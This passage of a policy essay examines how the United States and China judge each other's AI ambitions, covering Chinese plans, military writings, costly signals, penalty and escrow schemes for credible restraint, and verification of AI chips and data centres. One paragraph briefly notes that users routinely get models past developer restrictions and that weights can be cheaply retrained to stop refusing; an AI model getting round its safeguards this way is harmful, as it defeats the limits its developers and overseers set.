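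Analysts soon disagreed about what the new phrase meant. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the wording is deliberately cautious and implies no near-term deadline, and the Chinese term could also mean general-purpose AI, without the associations that "AGI" has in English. The LessWrong author complained that the drafters had given the subject "less than half a sentence in a 140-page document" and probably didn't understand it. A reader replied that these plans usually affect which officials win promotion, so even half a sentence could have consequences. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* read the plan mainly as a call for China to use AI as widely as possible. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) stressed the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" to make China a technological leader.

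A phrase like this can't settle whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence. A racing government might well include a cautious line about AGI to direct officials without alarming foreigners. A government interested mainly in applications might include the same line because its plan covers nearly everything. Suppose an American analyst initially puts the chance that Beijing is racing at 30%. If 60% of racing governments and 50% of applications-focused ones would include such a line, the analyst should raise that estimate to 34%.

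Beijing's use of its chips would be more informative. A chip running a hospital's AI system can't train a new model at the same time, though Johnson may be right that deployment and research support each other in the long run. China has few chips, so a government in a hurry to reach superintelligence would probably concentrate them in one or two laboratories before supplying hospitals. Singer and Sheehan report that in 2025 China's leaders instead encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster. This supports Chan's view over Johnson's, although outsiders can't see how Chinese companies divide their chips between research and customers.

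Past behavior also offers some evidence of a state's aims. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing tightens its control over AI when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. From 2020 to 2022, many in the Party thought China had largely caught up with the United States. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and halted the stock-market listing of its affiliate Ant Group. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which showed that China was behind. The following April, Chinese regulators proposed rules that would have required AI companies to guarantee that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was practically impossible. By July, after objections from scholars and companies, the regulators had softened the rules.

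Beijing spent two years frightening its own technology companies, which a government that put superintelligence above everything else would be unlikely to have done. It did this when it thought it was doing well and changed course when it learned otherwise, so its aims seem to depend partly on its estimate of its own capability, as an opportunistic state's do. If Chinese models drew level with American ones, the same leaders might decide to race, or they might decide it was safe to bring the companies back under control.

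### What Chinese military writers saw in America

The 2017 plan that American agencies seem to be paraphrasing was partly a response to the United States. Some of the evidence comes from *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, by the political scientist Jinghan Zeng. He searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles and reviewed all 140 he found, published between 1988 and 2022. The writers included military officers, defense engineers, policy analysts and academics. Zeng also used software to count word frequencies in the articles, which total more than 800,000 characters.

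Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, and the writers named it more often than all other countries combined. They used it as a measure of China's progress and as a model to copy. Most thought China was behind, and they wrote more about catching up than overtaking. In the same period, prominent Americans warned that China was winning, and a former Pentagon software chief said in 2021 that it had already won.

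Chinese writers judged American aims largely from published strategies. In 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced what became the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep America's military advantage with new technology. Wang Li, who worked for a large Chinese state-owned defense electronics company, wrote that the Americans were trying to "widen the gap with potential opponents" and that China urgently needed to catch up. In 2016 the White House published two reports on AI, which many Chinese strategists took as a sign that Washington intended to make AI a national strategy.

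China published its own plan the next year. Zeng says China quickly imitated the American approach, and other analysts have found close similarities between the documents. China had AI programs before 2016 and would probably have written some plan anyway, but its strategists read American plans as evidence that the United States wanted to pull further ahead, and Beijing wrote its plan partly in response. US agencies now treat the goal of that plan as evidence that China wants to displace the United States.

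AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, made an even stronger impression than the White House reports. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) describes high-level seminars that the Chinese military held on the first match. Its strategists thought that a machine able to master Go might also help commanders plan battles. Some expected a battlefield "singularity", when fighting would become too fast for people to follow and keeping humans in control of weapons would be a handicap.

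The most cited and most downloaded article in Zeng's collection explains how AlphaGo works and how an army might use the same methods. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, warned elsewhere that a country falling behind in military AI may never catch up, "because war may not give you time".

AlphaGo was evidence of capability but almost no evidence of American intentions, since a London laboratory owned by Google had built it to play a board game. Hu's reasoning resembles Mearsheimer's and doesn't require any view of those intentions, because falling behind is dangerous if there is any chance of war.

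Zeng's method probably makes Chinese opinion look more uniform than it was. People who write about military AI tend to believe in it, as Zeng points out, and some work for organizations that would receive funding for it. Among the few doubters, Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that adopting AI too quickly could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The articles are also public and do not give the military's official position.

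In 2022 the United States gave China a much stronger reason for suspicion than before. In September Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. In October Washington restricted exports of those chips to China. Singer and Sheehan write that at the time the controls seemed to threaten the survival of Chinese AI development. Sullivan had stated the aim openly, and Washington imposed the controls even though they cost American companies sales, so Chinese observers had good grounds for believing him. They still had to guess whether Washington wanted the lead to protect itself or to hold China down. According to US agencies, Beijing has long believed that Washington wants to hold China down.

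Recent Chinese documents sound more confident. The information scientist Meicen Sun told MIT FutureTech that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers were still trying not to fall too far behind. Janes, a defense publisher, reports that the 2026 Five-Year Plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, a term Chinese officers were already using when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. Officers who still feared falling behind would give it the same priority, though an American reader may see it as a sign of growing ambition.

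### The Manhattan Project proposal

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, which the United States used within weeks of the first test. Beijing's internal assessment of the proposal is secret, but the public evidence supports two very different readings of it.

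A Chinese analyst using Johnson's method could make an alarming case about American aims, and it would rest on more explicit statements than Johnson's does. The analyst could cite the commission's proposal and Trump's declaration, quoted by Rendall and his co-authors, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The administration named its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and has said it wants global dominance in AI. In November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

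A skeptic could reply that the commission can only make recommendations, and that the Genesis Mission is about using AI in science, not building AGI. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and his co-authors point out that a government determined to win a race would be unlikely to do that.

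Most Americans in Washington would find the skeptic more convincing, because they know how many commission reports Congress ignores. They have much less experience judging which lines in a Chinese plan officials take seriously. Rendall and his co-authors worry that talk of a race could push Beijing into one. A Chinese official wouldn't have to believe the whole alarming case to react that way. The commission's proposal might seem worth preparing for if it had even a modest chance of becoming policy.

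### Whose intentions count

Some of the boldest statements about AI come from companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence "the ultimate goal". Johnson cites this as a sign of how China's government views them. But Wu was speaking at Alibaba's own cloud-computing conference, where he had a commercial motive, and American executives say similar things without direction from Washington.

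Chan makes nearly the opposite mistake by contrasting the American obsession with AGI, which he finds mainly in the laboratories, with the practical goals of Chinese policymakers. He concedes that some Chinese founders talk about AGI too. Comparing companies with companies and governments with governments would show a smaller difference between the two countries.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how sharply a company and its government can disagree over the use of the company's models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation two to one and that Anthropic had asked for a rehearing. According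 to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

A foreign analyst would have been wrong to treat Anthropic's rules as a guide to American military plans. The Pentagon's refusal is only weak evidence that it plans to build the weapons Anthropic objected to, since any defense ministry would dislike a supplier that could veto its operations. But it does show that the US government wanted to keep the option to build them and was willing to fight one of its best AI companies over it.

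Chinese companies have less room to resist their government. Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief (*The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*) that Alibaba and Tencent work under heavy government oversight and have legal obligations to the state. Beijing could have silenced Wu if it had objected to his speech. It did not silence him, which suggests that the Party finds his goal acceptable, but not that the Party shares it.

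A company's aims are probably most useful for estimating capability. If Alibaba or OpenAI tries to build superintelligence and succeeds, its government may be able to take control of the result, whatever it had planned beforehand. So Wu's remark should matter to Washington even if it reveals nothing about Xi's intentions.

### How the record fits the theses

Yarhi-Milo tested her theses on secret memos, minutes and private letters. Anyone testing them on AI has only what the two governments have chosen to publish, and officials often have reasons to say in public what they don't believe. Trump praised his friendship with Xi while toasting a guest. Carter, by contrast, sounded harsher about the Soviet Union in public in 1978 than he was in private. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in March 2026 that the threat assessment she was presenting did not represent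 "my personal views or opinions" (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). The US government normally reviews its secret papers for release after 25 years, and China may never open its own.

So far, the selective attention thesis describes Trump better than it describes the agencies. He judges Xi by their personal dealings, much as Reagan came to judge Gorbachev. According to the thesis, the agencies should infer China's aims from things they can count. Their 2026 report counts missiles, and predicts that the number able to threaten the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, but its chapter on AI contains no figures for Chinese chips, data centers or models. The chapter gives no evidence for its account of China's aim in AI, which seems to come from a published plan.

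The agencies also depart from the capabilities thesis on other subjects. They report that China is improving the forces it would need to seize Taiwan, but judge that its leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027. They cite China's conduct over the Busan agreement, which Trump and Xi reached in South Korea in October 2025, as evidence that Beijing wants stable economic relations. According to the behavior thesis, observers use this kind of evidence. But the agencies add that China sometimes reduces tension to "buy time to strengthen its position", which is close to what their predecessors wrote about Gorbachev. Their predecessors were wrong, but Gorbachev was giving up far more than Xi has.

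On the Chinese side, the officers who studied AlphaGo come closest to Mearsheimer's view of how states behave. They saw that a potential enemy might soon be much stronger and wanted to catch up without waiting to find out what it planned. When Chinese writers did discuss American intentions, they relied on strategy papers, as American analysts of China do. Both sides seem to believe the ambitions stated in these papers but doubt the promises of restraint, although strategists who believe that rivals lie about their plans might have ignored the papers altogether.

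## Whether a state can make its promises about AI believable

Rivals tend to doubt promises of restraint, so a government that really meant to hold back would need more than a promise to convince them. In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner suggested how it could do so in *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief for CSET, a technology research center at Georgetown University. They took the four kinds of costly signal that Quek had used to explain threats and looked for examples of each in AI.

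### What became of the first proposals

Public commitments tie a government's hands if breaking them would embarrass it. The brief's examples include policy statements, votes in international bodies and promises to test models. President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Daniels soon discussed it in *Costly signaling* (2023), an article on the value of clear signals. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Revoking it did him little political harm, since his party had campaigned on repealing it. Foreign governments that had taken the order as an American commitment learned that it bound only Biden's administration.

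Money spent on testing facilities is a sunk cost, but the purpose of those facilities can change. The US government founded an institute in 2023 to test AI for safety. The next administration kept the institute, renamed it CAISI in 2025, and has since used it partly to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones.

The brief's installment costs include tools that track what a data center's chips are doing, which are still mostly at the research stage. The brief also gives the example of Anthropic, which delayed its first Claude model until a competitor released something similar, giving up early sales to avoid speeding up a race. This kind of restraint has become more common. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at cyberattacks and gave access only to selected technology partners, according to the University of Maryland's *The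 Deferral Trap*. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) points to other companies restricting their most capable models.

Anthropic was trying to protect the public from hackers. An analyst in Beijing could instead see an American company with a powerful cyberattack tool that it shares only with partners it chooses. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns of this kind of problem, noting that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about their costs differently from governments.

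Reducible costs include spending on models whose workings people can understand. A developer pays more at first and recovers some of the money later, perhaps because such models are easier to fix. But a government planning to dominate its neighbors would also want AI it understood, so other states can learn little about its plans from this spending.

The brief defines a costly signal as one where the sender loses something "if they back down". That describes a public promise quite well, but it doesn't describe spending on a laboratory, because the money is gone whether or not the government keeps its word. This difference matters a great deal when the promise is about AI.

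### Why paying in advance fails

*Demonstrating Restraint*, published by L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest in February 2026, considers the hardest case, in which a rival fears that AI will soon give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on its rivals and keep that position. Patell and Guest doubt that the United States could gain such an advantage, because it would also have to make retaliation nearly harmless. But a rival that feared it enough might attack first, and the war could do Americans great harm even if they won. To prevent such an attack, the United States would have to promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if it easily could, and those countries would have to believe the promise.

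The power shift problem is one of two reasons Patell and Guest identify why a state's promises about AI might not be believable. The promise has to hold after the country that made it has become far stronger. A $100 billion fine would hurt the United States today but might be trivial to an economy that AI had made many times larger. Allies' disapproval would also matter less if the country no longer needed them.

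The other is the type shift problem. In game theory, a state's "type" is what it is really like, in this case how much it would want to exploit its advantage. Elections replace the people who made the promise, and those who stay may want more once they can get it. Rosato raised the same worry about future intentions in general. The problem is worse here because no official has ever held so much power, so nobody can tell from officials' records what they would do with it.

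Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's models of threats to this situation. In their model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival holds off, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to use it.

Suppose each side's payoff is −10 from a war now and 0 from peace. An aggressive US government would gain 40 by using its advantage to dominate, while a restrained one would gain nothing by doing so. Being left alone is therefore worth 10 to a restrained government, which avoids a war, and 50 to an aggressive one, which also gets to dominate.

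A restrained government would pay up to 10 in advance to be left alone, but an aggressive one would pay that too, so the payment doesn't help a rival tell them apart. Raising the price to 20 makes matters worse, because only an aggressive government would think it worth paying. Withdrawing tanks prevents a hostile state from launching a surprise attack, whereas spending money on a laboratory leaves its future advantage intact.

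Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the state bears them whether it behaves well or badly. Two of the four categories in the CSET brief are therefore poor ways to show restraint in this extreme case. Accounting for chips may still be worth doing, but only because it lets a rival see how the chips are used, and it would be just as useful if it were free.

### Penalties for betrayal

A penalty that applies only if the state breaks its promise works better than an advance payment. The table compares an advance payment of 8 with a penalty of 45.

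| What happens | Restrained government | Aggressive government |
|---|---|---|
| Rival attacks now | −10 | −10 |
| Pays 8 in advance, is left alone, does as it likes | −8 | 32 |
| Accepts the penalty and keeps its promise | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts the penalty and breaks its promise | −45 | −5 |

With the penalty in place, even an aggressive government does better by keeping its promise. The appendices to *Demonstrating Restraint* prove the general condition, V<sub>D</sub> ≤ m, where V<sub>D</sub> is what an aggressive state would gain from dominance and m is the penalty. In the example, any penalty of at least 40 is enough.

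Both kinds of government would then make the promise and keep it. The rival would never find out which kind it was facing. In Kydd's model of reassurance, a state becomes less afraid by learning about the other's intentions, but here it becomes less afraid because those intentions no longer matter. Even Mearsheimer could accept this kind of promise in principle, because it requires no trust.

In practice, the rival has to estimate how much an aggressive American government would gain from dominance, or at least the most it could gain. If the true gain is 100, a penalty of 45 is too small to deter that government.

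Patell and Guest find one exception to the rule that the rival learns nothing. An aggressive government may dread having the advantage and not using it, perhaps because the rival would later catch up. If it dreads this at least as much as a war now, and the penalty is at least 50, it will refuse to make the promise, revealing that it is aggressive. Such governments are probably rare, though, so a rival could hardly count on facing one.

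In the appendix on type shifts, a rival refrains from attacking a restrained state only if p ≤ c/V<sub>B</sub>, where p is the probability that the state turns aggressive, c is the cost of attacking now and V<sub>B</sub> is the loss from being dominated. If c is 10 and V<sub>B</sub> is 100, the rival can accept a 10% chance that the state turns aggressive. If V<sub>B</sub> is 1,000, it can accept only a 1% chance.

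The appendix doesn't qualify this limit, which assumes that a state that turns aggressive will break its promise. But a big enough penalty would deter the new leaders just as it would have deterred the old ones, so p should be the probability that future leaders want dominance more than they fear the penalty. A large penalty therefore helps with both problems, as long as future leaders can't cancel it.

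### Finding a penalty that is large enough

Embarrassment is probably too small a penalty to make a state's promises about AI believable. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment in which the risk of a damaged reputation made assurances more believable, which is more encouraging than the experiments Yoder cites. But voters might well forgive a betrayal that put the United States ahead. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, though a state that dominated the world could ignore them.

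Congress could make betrayal harder by insisting on a say before any first strike, meaning a surprise attack intended to prevent or limit retaliation. The requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and last only hours. Presidents can also limit notice of some covert operations to eight congressional leaders. In 2025, the Trump administration bombed Iranian nuclear sites without asking Congress, maintaining that it didn't need approval.

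A state could instead put something valuable in escrow, where a third party holds it and returns it only if the state keeps its word. This reverses Quek's example of reducible costs, in which a government builds bomb shelters and recovers part of the expense by fighting. A government with assets in escrow recovers them by not fighting. The same condition applies, so the deposit has to be worth at least V<sub>D</sub>.

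If the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive state could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips in a foreign country and using them remotely. The United States could leave the chips there indefinitely and still use them, and the host could seize or destroy them after a betrayal. Chinese companies that rent chips abroad are already in a somewhat similar position, although nobody designed it as a promise. The drawback is that whoever controls the chips can withhold them for other reasons, as Washington's moves in November 2026 to cut off those rentals show.

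The deposit might also lose its value if a country with very powerful AI could easily replace the chips. Patell and Guest speculate about instead using prized historical artifacts, which AI would not make more plentiful. The country might also take its deposit back by force. The host could destroy the deposit at the first sign of an attack, so the aggressor would have to strike two targets at once.

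A third possibility is an automatic penalty. For example, a switch might cut the power to America's own military data centers if sensors detected an American first strike. The closest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If any participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognize them. Enforcing the penalty therefore still depended partly on other governments. A switch that worked without other governments would avoid that problem, but a false alarm, whether accidental or staged, could then disarm a country that had done nothing wrong.

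### Making betrayal impossible

A government could also try to remove its own ability to break its promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls such measures foreclosure guarantees. Developers might write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how a model should behave, then train the model to refuse requests that would violate that sovereignty. Or they might build models without the most threatening skills.

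No one can guarantee either at present. Users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. A guarantee would also have to cover the later models and inventions that today's AI systems help create. An AI that refused to plan an attack might still help design a better sensor or engine, which the military could then use without the AI's involvement. Blocking every such invention would mean giving up much of the science that makes AI attractive.

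Weapons might be easier to limit than the AI that designs them. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that work only in defense, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1987. A missile interceptor that fires only after an attack begins would be useless for a first strike, provided that neither side could make it misidentify the attacker. A simpler version would disable a missile if it entered a particular country's airspace. This would depend only on the missile's location, not on who had started the war. In either case, the rival would need to know that these weapons made up most of the American arsenal and that no factory was building unrestricted ones.

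### Why checking is hard

Nearly all of these measures require the rival to check that the AI systems it knows about have the promised limits, and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. The second is much harder to check, because a search that finds no hidden systems can't fully prove that none exist.

Political scientists have studied the same difficulty with ordinary weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) begin by asking why states rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so could save them much of the expense of arming. A state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect it, and with good enough inspections, the two sides wouldn't need to trust each other.

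They argue that inspections reveal too much. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how thick its walls are and where its guards stand. A workable agreement has to make cheating visible without giving the inspecting side so much information that it would rather attack than comply. For some weapons, no level of openness meets both requirements.

Their model also gives the minimum quality of monitoring. Ignoring the lower value of future gains, a state has no reason to cheat in secret if:

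[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is the gain from successful cheating, and k is the cost of the effort. Suppose S is 20, G is 60 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success, monitoring has to detect at least 17% of unfinished efforts. If it has a 30% chance, monitoring has to detect at least 79%.

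Automated AI research could make secret efforts succeed faster, which would raise the standard inspectors must meet. Coe and Vaynman also assume that successful arming becomes known at once, but a laboratory could keep a successful AI model secret, so the standard for AI is probably even higher.

Their historical cases support the theory fairly well. Between the world wars France wanted thorough inspections because it needed to know that Germany was still weaker. Britain resisted them because inspectors might discover British weaknesses. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. After 1991 Iraq obstructed inspectors partly because Saddam Hussein thought the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow him. This bears on the 2002 Estimate, because it gave Saddam a reason to hide from inspectors even though he no longer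 had the weapons they were looking for.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why it is harder to make believable promises about some technologies than others. They assessed how easily an observer could tell military from civilian uses of 24 military technologies, and how widely armies and businesses used each one. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they might see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

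| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognize | Long-range missiles: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: limits, with few or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognize | Nuclear materials: intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and many drones: almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology shows why inspections are sometimes acceptable. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

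Vaynman and Volpe put AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. Telling a military AI system from a civilian one may require access to its inner workings, which could reveal secrets about everything else that uses the same methods. They expect these obstacles to be insurmountable and suggest that states make rules about behavior instead. A rule against attacking hospitals' computers, for example, doesn't require inspecting anyone's models. But other states can respond only after the damage is done, and they may be unable to respond at all if a rival has used a decisive advantage.

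Coe and Vaynman's argument is strongest against agreements that require inspectors to read code. It is weaker against agreements based on chips, which inspectors can count. The United States might also find inspections less dangerous than China would, since Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between transparency and security to be milder where civilian companies own the sites and a free press already reports much of what happens there. American laboratories would still have commercial secrets to protect from Chinese inspectors.

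Changes of leadership may sometimes help too. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarizes Vaynman's 2026 book, in which she argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or domestic unrest can make arms control possible. This eases the type shift problem somewhat, since a rival that can't predict the next government may want an agreement and inspectors in place before that government takes power. But the next government still might not honor the agreement.

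### What inspectors could verify now

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked for ways to reduce the conflict between openness and secrecy. They reviewed earlier work and interviewed 18 experts about rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. They found six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. The other three depend on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use.

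A device on the cables could compare the chips' activity with what the owner declared and report only whether the two matched. If it worked, a foreign government could learn that a model had passed an agreed test without seeing the model. This would weaken the case for putting AI in the dead zone. But many of the devices don't exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. Governments could use the methods based on people much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff and threatened the rest.

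Inspectors could start visiting known data centers now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that inspections take a lot of labor and can't watch a site continuously. It also reports an earlier judgment that the most demanding kind of AI audit, which is meant to catch active deception, isn't yet feasible.

Locating chips could become less intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes measuring how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. Officials could also demand at short notice that a buyer send back a few randomly chosen chips, which a smuggler couldn't do. Both methods are new, but the United States could test them on its own exports first, without a treaty.

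Hidden data centers are a worse problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three parts: controlling the chips in monitored buildings, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They think the first two are technically feasible, because inspectors could shut down a monitored building as a last resort and only a handful of companies make the parts and machines needed for advanced chips. They don't consider whether governments would agree to any of this.

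They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part to fail as AI needs less computing power. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings for only 15%. It was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

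At 40% of their theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, according to figures the company published that December. A site small enough to escape detection by satellite could therefore train such a model in less than a year, if its owners had Anthropic's methods.

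Using a finished model takes even fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that inspectors could be highly confident of catching forbidden research by classifying what monitored chips are doing only if they monitored virtually all the relevant groups of chips.

| What a rival wants to check | How ready the methods are |
|---|---|
| Which chips are in a declared building | Inspectors could do it now, but not continuously |
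| Roughly where a particular chip is | New methods, ready for trials |
| What declared chips are computing | Needs substantial research |
| Whether a large hidden data center exists | Satellites are reliable above about 10 megawatts |
| Whether a small one exists | Depends on whistleblowers, spies and sales records |

A government could do a lot now to show where its chips are, but much less to show how it is using them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and an AI agreement could easily improve on that. But a promise about a decisive advantage depends on what is in the last row of the table, where one missed site might be enough to break the promise.

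### How much reassurance is enough

Perfect reassurance is probably impossible, but Patell and Guest argue that a rival only has to fear being dominated less than it fears starting a war.

The rival may also be unsure that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that Washington would use it against other countries. Suppose it puts these chances at 60%, 70% and 50%. The combined chance of domination is then 21%. If the rival would lose 10 by attacking and 100 by being dominated, it holds off whenever the chance of domination is 10% or less. American promises would have to lower the last estimate from 50% to about 24%, which is much easier than lowering it to zero.

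Several weak measures together might make an American promise believable. A law giving Congress a role, a few thousand chips held abroad and regular inspections of the largest data centers would each leave obvious loopholes, but an aggressive government would have to get around all three. If the rival expects to catch up in five years, the promise might need to last only until then. Regular talks, such as the AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up, could help Washington find out whether its measures were working before a frightened rival acted.

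This is a good answer to anyone who rejects restraint because no promise can be certain, but it depends on the numbers. If the rival's loss from domination were 1,000, American promises would have to lower the last estimate to about 2%, which the measures available today probably couldn't do.

Making promises believable also gets harder as AI improves. If it became clear that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States was about to gain one, the first two estimates would rise toward 100%. Even with the milder loss of 100, the rival would then need to believe that the chance of Washington using its advantage was at most 10%. The United States would have to be most convincing when it was closest to no longer needing other states' trust. Inspections and deposits also take years to arrange.

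## Which way of judging would prevail when capability is hidden and promises cannot be checked

A government may have to judge a rival's AI program before any inspections or chip deposits are in place. Suppose a great power announces that AI now does most of its AI research and says the work serves only commerce and safety. The models it releases are about a year behind the best foreign ones, but it may be keeping a much stronger one in-house. Satellites can find its large data centers but can't show what the chips inside are doing, and the country admits no inspectors.

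The announcement is almost worthless as evidence. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* makes the same point about Iran, which insists its nuclear program is peaceful and would say so just as firmly if it weren't.

### What each position predicts

Mearsheimer would expect presidents and analysts alike to ignore the promise, ask how strong the hidden model could be, and speed up their own program as much as their resources allowed. The modest releases wouldn't calm them, because a state with a very strong model has good reasons to hide it.

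Under the capabilities thesis, observers infer the rival's aims from the power they can see. They conclude that the rival is hostile if its data centers are multiplying, and that its aims are limited if it seems to have few chips and mediocre models. If the rival hid its program well, they would therefore misjudge both its capabilities and its aims.

The behavior thesis predicts that officials will look for a sacrifice, such as letting foreigners into the data centers, and become more suspicious if the rival refuses. A refusal should be weaker evidence of hostile intentions with AI than with tanks, because a benign government also has commercial secrets to protect and few ways to make a promise about AI believable.

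Rosato would predict only that nobody will become confident that the rival has good intentions. As his British case showed, this prediction is a better guide to what officials will believe than to what they will do.

The selective attention thesis is the only one that expects leaders and agencies to rely on different evidence.

| Position | Leaders | Agencies | News that would change their view |
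|---|---|---|---|
| Mearsheimer | Assume the worst and speed up | The same | Signs that the hidden model is weak |
| Capabilities thesis | Infer aims from visible growth | The same | A new data center |
| Behavior thesis | Infer aims from sacrifices | The same | Inspectors admitted |
| Rosato | Remain uncertain | The same | None, for long |
| Selective attention | Split according to prior beliefs and personal impressions | Infer aims from what they can count | For leaders, a broken personal promise; for agencies, a new data center |

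If photographs showed a large new data center, the capabilities thesis predicts that everyone would see the rival as more hostile, while the selective attention thesis predicts that mainly the agencies would. If the rival's leader broke a promise made to the president in person, the selective attention thesis predicts that the White House would change its view of the rival but the agencies' reports would hardly change. Judging by the Cold War cases, its prediction about leaders is the most likely to be right. Its prediction about agencies is less certain, because the American agencies' 2026 chapter on AI did not count chips.

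### When a better estimate of capability matters

None of these predictions settles how worried a government has to be before it acts. In an illustrative version of Singer's formula, both terms are probabilities, and the threat is the chance that the rival is hostile multiplied by the chance that it has a decisive capability. The government acts when the threat exceeds 0.08, which would be a sensible threshold if acting did 8 units of harm, domination by the rival would do 100, and acting was sure to prevent that domination. Analysts in this example can say only that the chance of a decisive capability is between 0.1 and 0.6.

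| Observer's estimate of hostility | Lowest threat | Highest threat | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (assumes hostility) | 0.10 | 0.60 | Always acts |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.30 | Acts if capability is above 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Never acts |

An observer's prior beliefs about a rival determine whether evidence about its capability matters. Observers who assume the rival is hostile, or who think hostility improbable, can ignore analysts' estimates of its capability, so a better estimate is useful only to those who are undecided.

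The table's first and last rows are extreme, so the lesson is less bleak than it looks. With these numbers, the capability estimate can change the decision of anyone who puts the chance of hostility between about 13% and 80%, which probably includes most officials who have thought about the question. But more satellite photographs would not settle an argument between one official at 10% and another at 90%, because they would disagree about what to do at every point in the analysts' range.

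Multiplying the two numbers this way also assumes that hostile and benign governments are equally likely to have a decisive capability. An official might think the rival has only a 10% chance of being hostile but be 85% sure that a hostile government in its position would have built and hidden such a capability. The threat is then 0.085, just enough to act on. But nobody has observed the hidden model, so the 85% comes entirely from the official's ideas about what hostile governments do. Team B reasoned this way about Soviet submarine detection.

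### Models of war over a hidden program

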